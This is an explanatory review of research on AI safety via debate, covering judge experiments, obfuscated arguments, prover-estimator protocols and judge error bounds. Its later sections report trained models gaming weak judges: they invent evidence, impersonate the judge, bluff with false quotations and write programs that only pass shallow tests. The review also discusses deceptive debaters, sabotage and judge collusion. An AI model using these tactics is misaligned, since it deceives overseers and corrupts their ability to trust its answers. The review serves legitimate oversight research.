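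Some judges answered the same question before and after the debate, while others answered a different question about the same technology afterwards. A third group questioned a consultant, another copy of Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the judge did | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
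| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |

Only the improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Nineteen judges in that group changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Consultancy changed more minds, but 16 judges moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. It also raised confidence the most, even though accuracy did not improve.

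### How much the judges improved

The judges who read these debates started below 50% accuracy, which gave them plenty of room to improve. Carro and colleagues selected judges for a balance of general beliefs, not for wrong answers, and the 45 judges with a false general belief got only 20% of the specific questions right at first. In the consultancy group, judges with a false general belief started at 37.5%, so a consultant had fewer mistakes to correct.

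Judges with a false belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, but they started so low that the debate could have raised their accuracy merely by confusing them. Judges who become unsure and start guessing move towards 50%, so confusion would also have lowered the accuracy of the other judges, who started at 62%. Their accuracy rose to 70% instead, which suggests that the debates conveyed some real information, although this increase amounts to only four people.

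The final accuracy was modest, with 53 of 92 judges correct. If every judge had guessed, a result at least this far from half, in either direction, would occur about one time in six. Judges who had started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judges could not read, where they could rely on verified quotations, human judges reached 88% accuracy.

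Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The difference in improvement, a 16-point gain compared with a 2.5-point loss, is more convincing, but the unequal starting points make it harder to interpret.

There is also little evidence that judges applied what they learned to related questions, on which their accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues think the benefit did transfer, because these judges finished about as accurate as those who answered the debated question. But the groups were small, and the data are compatible with judges doing anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better on the debated question than on a related one. A larger experiment would be worthwhile, because a debate that corrects a judge's understanding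 of a whole subject would be much more useful than one that settles a single question.

The researchers wrote the questions from reliable sources but had no specialists check them, which adds some uncertainty. The participants' beliefs were also fairly weak, with an average initial confidence below 60 out of 100. People who care about a subject may be harder to correct.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

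Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had read debates on their own with those who later discussed them with other people. These judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the judgements. A supervisor who used the higher threshold would discard most judgements and still be wrong a quarter of the time.

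Voting produced the best results. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, without bringing them together, and counted their answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant with both methods, but weighting the votes gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority.

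Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, participants discussed a debate they had read in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a researcher encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another, each participant exchanged short messages with two AI models told to support opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change. Average confidence rose by about five points in both experiments. The pattern resembles consultancy, where people also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

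### When the judge is a model

Many debate experiments use models as judges because people are slow and expensive, so it matters whether models and people respond to debate similarly. Rahman and colleagues found model judges promising. They gave GPT-4o a description of each human judge's background and beliefs about COVID-19 and asked it to judge as that person. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew this description. Human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a description was right in 69.8%.

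Carro and colleagues' results were less encouraging. The larger models they tested already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but four others showed no reliable change, including Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Three small open-weight models became less accurate, though the decline was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

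The order of the arguments caused many of the small models' errors. Carro and colleagues showed them every debate twice, once with the argument for the correct answer first and once with it second. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first but only 27% when it came second, so a model like this would mostly reward whichever debater spoke first.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told models what to believe about each technology. Claude Sonnet 4, when assigned a false belief, got 13% of questions right before the debate and 8% afterwards, though this fall was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20%. These results may be weak evidence of how models revise beliefs they really hold, because the researchers told each model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its answer if the debate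 gave it strong reasons. A model might have kept its false answer because the debate didn't persuade it, or just because it was following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

A panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, did not become significantly more accurate by voting after a debate. When the copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Seven copies did no better than three. Panels of seven that combined different models and different personal descriptions improved from 58% to 64% with discussion. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the descriptions together, so they can't tell which one helped.

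In the panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% compared with 18% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest this might challenge Irving and colleagues' premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and in the mixed panels judges with wrong answers gave in more often. A judge who gives in may also be following the majority without finding its arguments better.

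Carro and colleagues propose that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to abandon an existing belief. This would explain why human judges gained more than model judges in their experiments, and why model judges benefited in Khan and colleagues' debates, where they could not see the story. It fits Carro and colleagues' human results less well, because judges with false beliefs improved more than the others. Those beliefs were mostly guesses about subjects the judges had barely heard of, so correcting them may have been similar to supplying new information.

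### What else affects a verdict

A debate cannot usefully inform a judge who responds to something other than the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Presentation shifted their verdicts even though the facts of the story stayed the same.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This difference may not be due to speaking order, because the study used only four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to solve. Showing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their model judges, would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

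After giving a verdict, 242 judges explained their reasoning. Those who focused on physical evidence had chosen the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards physical evidence might help them. But people who were already good at solving mysteries may have been the ones who noticed this evidence, in which case pointing it out to others would help less than these figures imply.

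## Arguments too long to check and errors that judges share

In the experiments described so far, the judge could read everything the debaters wrote, but an argument for a difficult technical conclusion may have thousands of steps. Debate was supposed to handle such arguments by narrowing the dispute to one small question, as in the example of counting primes. This works only if the honest debater can find the false step and the judge answers the small question correctly.

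### Physics debates and cross-examination

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired through a crowdworking site, were often careless. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

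When debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of the argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore required both sides to state explicit claims in each round. One disputed claim went forward to the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

Ambiguity was harder to prevent. A dishonest debater could use a phrase such as "the force on the ball" vaguely at the start and later give it whichever meaning suited the point under discussion. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the software saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a definite flaw to attack, or risk giving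 inconsistent answers.

Human debaters can't be copied partway through a debate, so the experimenters had a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer on the debater's behalf. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant. In another version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could go back and change earlier moves.

In theory, cross-examination extends the questions that debate can settle under perfect play from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Like the original result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's human debaters found a dishonest strategy that cross-examination did not stop.

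### One false step among a million

An obfuscated argument contains a false step that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can feasibly locate. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether 8,633 is prime. It equals 89 × 97, but Alice claims it is prime because no number from 2 to 92 divides it. (If it had a factor above 92, it would also have one below.) She splits her claim in two: no number from 2 to 46 divides it, and no number from 47 to 92 does. Bob can find the false step here by trying some divisions. He finds that 89 divides 8,633, so he challenges the second claim. They keep splitting the range until the judge only has to check whether 89 divides 8,633.

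Barnes and Christiano use the same question about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is also the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. When she splits the range in two, he knows that one of her claims is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. After 20 splits, only one of about a million ranges contains a factor, and Bob can do little better than pick one at random.

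Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat a debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge would then not expect him to find the factor. But they also give a recipe that works for any false claim *F*. Alice chooses a statement *A* that is hard to settle and about as likely to be true as false, and then claims both

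*A* and "if *A*, then *F*".

The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because *F* is false. Bob can prove that exactly one claim is false without knowing which. With slightly more elaborate statements, Alice can split each claim again without adding more false ones. After ten rounds, she has made 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

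The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps when the debaters had worked through less than half of it. On the smallest steps, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points. The honest one was almost certain, and the dishonest one claimed to be 96% sure. If they disagreed that much about each of 30 independent and necessary steps, the honest debater would be almost certain of the conclusion and the dishonest one would be 29% sure of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

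The researchers believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples but no counts of how often the strategy won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often trained debaters would use them successfully.

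### Why better explaining would not help

A better teacher might have won the debate about P and BPP, in which the honest side never noticed the judge's misunderstanding. Skill at explaining does not solve the RSA problem, because even a teacher who knew exactly what the judge was thinking would not know which range contains the factor. Bob can explain clearly that Alice has made a mistake somewhere, but Alice can say the same about Bob's proof that the number is not prime.

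A related difficulty looks more like the curse of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more conclusions than they could support with arguments a layperson can check step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten the argument, and may trust them because of experience. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will become messy. The physicist can tell the judge this, but the judge would need similar experience to know whether to believe it.

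An expert's judgement based on experience may have no omitted steps to recover, so the expert must construct a new argument to justify it, one that does not match the original reasoning. The expert may also struggle to find mistakes in that new argument.

The new argument could also be too long for an AI system to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 introduction to the problem, points out that a computation that is short in the form an AI system uses can be impossibly long in a form people can judge. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the AI version's length, a thousand steps would become a billion.

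### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. They developed it with Georgios Piliouras. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, begins by saying how likely that answer is to be true. Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
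2. Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim. These can depend on whether the earlier claims in the list are true.
3. The judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave for the larger claim.
4. Alice chooses a smaller claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that claim.

In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses when it is wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, so she can earn something by being right even when Bob is honest too.

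The stakes grow each round. If they triple, for example from 3 to 9 to 27, the third round is worth more than the first two combined. If Bob denies a true claim, he must eventually contradict his earlier estimates or face the judge's verdict. An honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost, provided her argument meets a condition described below.

Now suppose Alice is lying. She makes eight claims, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the first claim a 7/8 chance of being true. If the first is true, he gives the second 6/7, and so on, until he gives the eighth no chance if all the others are true. By his estimates, the probability that all eight are true is

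7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Bob has said that Alice's conclusion is false without saying where she went wrong. If she chooses the first claim and says that 7/8 is too low, she is right seven times in eight and gains 1/8 each time. The other time she loses 7/8, so she gains nothing on average. She does no better by saying that the estimate is too high.

Most obfuscated arguments are less tidy than this one. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can still produce estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof assumes that both debaters have similar knowledge, as two copies of a model would. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob could not handle.

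### Arguments that can tolerate small doubts

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose her argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, so by his estimates the conclusion has only a 37% chance. He is wrong by 63 percentage points about the conclusion but by only one point about each step, so Alice cannot point to a large error in any single step.

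A stable argument has parts that support each other. If three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% likely to be right, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. An argument that needs all three would hold only 73% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the basic claims that people have to judge. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is an open problem.

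A dishonest Alice gains nothing even if her argument is unstable, so Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Beth Barnes was impressed by the work, but replied that the protocol did not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes read it as excluding any argument where errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which the protocol does not provide because it accepts neither. Barnes also allowed that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

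The proof also does not guarantee that training will produce debaters who play the game well. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou reported the first complete test of the protocol with language models they trained by reinforcement learning. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and found that the theory's assumptions did not hold.

### Evidence that is wrong all at once

Independent evidence makes an argument stable because separate mistakes are unlikely to coincide. The 2026 forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works out what happens when mistakes do coincide. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three pieces is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, the pieces are all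 wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many pieces there are.

A judge who checks one piece at a time will find the same 10% error rate in both cases. For example, five analyses of a program might all conclude that it is secure because they rely on the same mistaken manual. Each looks reasonable, and their agreement seems reassuring to anyone who doesn't know about the manual. Goldman's disciples present the same problem, since their agreement with their teacher added no evidence.

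Weaker connections also limit the value of extra evidence. If *c* is the correlation between the errors of any two pieces, then *n* pieces are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones, as measured by how much their average varies. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand pieces are worth about 91, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100. This does not make voting useless. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 allows the majority of a very large number to be wrong at most about 0.6% of the time. But the original construction relies on the error shrinking towards zero as evidence accumulates, and correlated errors can prevent that.

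A newcomer to the subject wrote the post and asked others to check the argument. The basic calculation is correct, and the protocol's designers had already acknowledged that they could not verify independence in general. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but a dishonest prover could behave well until it had a clean record.

Correlated evidence is more dangerous than an openly unstable argument because it can make a false answer look well supported, while an unstable argument may leave a true answer without support. Someone therefore has to decide whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could do this accurately, and nobody has answered that question.

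### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

A debater who finds the false step still needs the judge to recognise that it is false. Judges in earlier experiments made systematic errors, such as trusting an answer because a model had given it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks whether a protocol can tolerate such errors if they are few and nobody knows where they are.

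Irving treats the human judge as an oracle, *H*, that answers questions. Its answers can vary because people do not always respond to a question in the same way. Irving assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up.

Irving's rule lets Bob overrule the judge on that fraction of questions. Before the debate, Bob chooses a test *R*, which gives 1 for questions where he will overrule the judge and 0 for all others. Where *R* gives 1, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes, as long as

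Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε

when questions *x* are drawn from μ.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's conclusion depends on one answer, Bob will change that answer and win, even if the judge was right. Alice can win only if her conclusion holds whichever 100 answers Bob changes. Bob could have chosen to change the answers the judge actually got wrong, so Alice's conclusion must also hold when those answers are corrected.

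As with stability, Alice, the honest debater, needs an argument that does not depend on any small group of claims. Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what happens with debaters who have realistic limits.

Bob cannot write down in advance how he would handle every possible question, so Irving adapts cross-examination. The software saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer, the software first asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge, then resets him so his earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The experimenters can sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not overrule the judge too often. Irving notes that Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

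### The questions debaters choose

The distribution μ could describe the questions people normally receive or the ones that trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their debates, and these may be very different. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly but nearly always get the other 1% wrong because the wording misleads them. A debater who chooses how to break up a problem can learn to reach those misleading questions often. If 90% of debates end on one, the judge will be wrong about 90% of the time, even though the judge is as good at answering questions as before.

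Bob's power to overrule the judge does not remove this problem. If he can overrule the judge on 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can correct only a small part of the judge's errors. If his limit is 1% of ordinary questions, he could correct all the errors, because the questions that come up in debates are rare elsewhere. But he could also overrule the judge's correct answers in nearly every debate, so an honest Alice would have little chance of winning.

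Researchers can run debates and record which questions trained debaters ask. They may not know the distribution of ordinary questions, which is harder to define. But Irving points out that the limit on human error is an assumption in both cases. Researchers can have a list of the questions without knowing how many of them people answer correctly.

Charlie Steiner raised a similar concern in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people always find claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable, Alice can exploit this because she writes the claims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob could try to predict the biased human answers, but those answers may contradict each other. Alice could then catch him either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent.

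Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation, in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If people are biased enough, the full computation can give the wrong answer, and using debate to reach that answer faster does not help. Irving was particularly worried about using such methods to check automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

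### Choosing a value for ε

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε. Many important questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's.

One of two approaches Irving suggested is to compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones, which researchers could sometimes get by spending more, for example on teams of better experts with more time. This requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard. It also detects only errors that the experts do not share, so the measured error rate could be too low for the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

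The other approach starts with the work the AI system needs to do. Researchers would raise ε until honest debaters could no longer make progress, then lower it slightly. Irving in effect called this "not amazing", since it sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe. If the largest workable value is 2% and people are wrong on 5% of the questions, the protocol will run well but give no assurance of safety.

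Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments strong enough to withstand Bob's changes. In a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, for example, only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs bear on that one, so Bob could change the answers to all the relevant questions and stay within his limit. Irving's reply did not address this example. Measuring ε against the questions that arise in such debates would make this harder for Bob, but would require people to be reliable on those questions.

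Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more errors when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and that manipulation can push their errors in a chosen direction. A single error rate doesn't capture this, so the value of ε measured with well-rested volunteers may be too low for judges facing a persuasive debater.

### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. They propose training the system through debate until it gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, then using it only where that many mistakes could not cause a disaster.

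The sketch assumes that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge, so good performance on ordinary questions is not enough. Buhl and colleagues divide this assumption into a limit on people's systematic errors and a limit on the simulation's systematic differences from the people it imitates.

They suggest supporting the limit on human error with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects without checkable answers. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable.

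The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would try to show through testing that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but they are unsure whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable model.

They also allow that the system may behave badly only where the judge cannot notice. They treat every remaining error as though it did the worst possible damage, and argue that successful sabotage would require more bad actions than the error limit allows. Even with this cautious assumption, the argument depends on having the right limit.

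Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They hope to improve it with better tools, suitable judges, and rules that let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. Restricting the system to technical AI research should avoid some moral and emotional biases, though people would still make reasoning errors. The prover-estimator protocol also lacks cross-examination, so Alice could change a term's meaning between parts of her argument. A judge who sees only the last small claim might judge it correctly and miss the inconsistency.

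## What training does to debaters who must convince a weak judge

Human experts who misjudge an audience often never find out, but a debater in training gets feedback from the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write whatever earned high rewards before, so after enough verdicts the debater writes arguments the judge accepts, even if it could not have predicted the judge's reactions when asked. These include false, poorly explained arguments as well as true, well-explained ones.

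Suppose a model can answer a hard problem in two ways. When it works carefully, it is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When it takes a shortcut and writes very confidently, it is right 40% of the time, but the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, careful work earns an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the shortcut earns 0.90. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common, and accuracy falls towards 40% while the reward rises, which researchers call reward hacking.

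### Early evidence from human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether feedback training has this effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's rewards came from models that predict human ratings, as is usual in RLHF. The second model's reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

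Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers about stories, with three minutes per answer and access to the text. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
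| Stories, general ratings of chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Programs written after training were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. The wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote.

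Later work has weakened the evidence about stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, at least 86% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The models that supplied the rewards were given none of the story. Under these conditions the trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing.

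Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend the design, arguing that many developers shorten texts in training and that real raters have no time to check long documents.

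Even with the correction, the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands. But the story experiments now mostly show what happens when the reward cannot depend on the truth, a narrower finding than the original title suggests. The programming result is more reliable. The software also cut short about a third of those problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

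### Adding a critic

A critic has a reason to expose such tricks, so debate might prevent a model from learning them. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters to argue for assigned answers about stories that the judge could not read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to how a developer would use debate. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the rewards instead of a person.

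A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, acted as both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, slightly more than the generator could at first, but the generator soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

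They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.53. If the judge comes to accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the score falls to 0.20, although the verdicts are still correct 72% of the time.

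Without a critic, this score fell steadily during training. The generator's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and remained near that level. A generator trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small improvement, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. The lack of a decline afterwards is probably worth more. A developer who has no correct answers to compare with cannot see when accuracy has peaked, and so does not know when to stop.

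Without a critic, the generator learned crude tricks. By the time training was 30% complete, it pretended to be the judge or the opponent and commented on its own solution in about 90% of cases. It also wrote with unearned authority and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A trick of this kind spreads quickly because it works on almost any question. A phrase that sways the judge on one geometry problem will probably sway it on the next, while learning to solve the first problem may not help with the second. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. Training on only a fifth of the problems harmed what the model learned from correct answers much more than what it learned about pleasing the judge.

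When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the generator learned to exploit it even faster. People in the neuroscience experiments had been good at choosing between explanations side by side, but nobody had optimized those explanations to be chosen.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated.

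A limit on length also limits how much a critic can explain. To show a weak judge that a proof overlooks a case, the critic may have to define a term, state the case and work through how it changes the answer. Human experts tend to leave out these steps when they explain something to novices, and a critic with 100 words may have to leave them out even if it knows the judge needs them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They would prefer a rule that lets the critic explain more without letting it win by sheer volume, but have not found one.

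In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic and based its rewards on the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict.

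Training put some pressure on the generator to explain itself. One of the critic's most successful strategies was to point out skipped steps or unjustified claims. Losing rewards this way gives the generator an incentive to fill in the missing steps, an incentive that an expert with the curse of knowledge usually lacks. The pressure was too weak to remove the habit, since the generator was still taking shortcuts late in training.

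The critic's other main strategy was to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it no reward.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behaviour in principle. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest available case whatever the facts. Developers would not use the critic after training, so its dishonesty does no harm if the generator still learns to be right. They are less happy with the transcripts, in which the critic wrote in capitals and insisted there were catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

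### Better answers from a worse judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on school competition problems, with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. The generator became more accurate during training, and more so with a critic than without one. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because the critic led it to reject more and more correct solutions.

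The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The same behaviour also fooled a stronger judge, but took longer to do so. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word.

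A generator can improve even under a judge who rejects most of its correct answers, probably because of how it is trained. The generator made eight attempts at each problem, and the software compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. When a problem's attempts include both kinds, the correct ones still earn more on average, so training favours them. The small difference in acceptance rates can therefore still teach the generator, although the judge's verdicts have become almost useless to a person who wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

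These results come from a single run of each version, and Wells and colleagues worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, so it had less to learn. The two studies also disagree less than they appear to, because Kenton and colleagues kept the judge reliable only by restricting the critic. When they weakened their judge by allowing it no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words, their critic also bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem.

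Letting the generator reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. With the reply, training with the weakened judge produced a generator nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and no reply. The reply was full of capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from a more civil debate.

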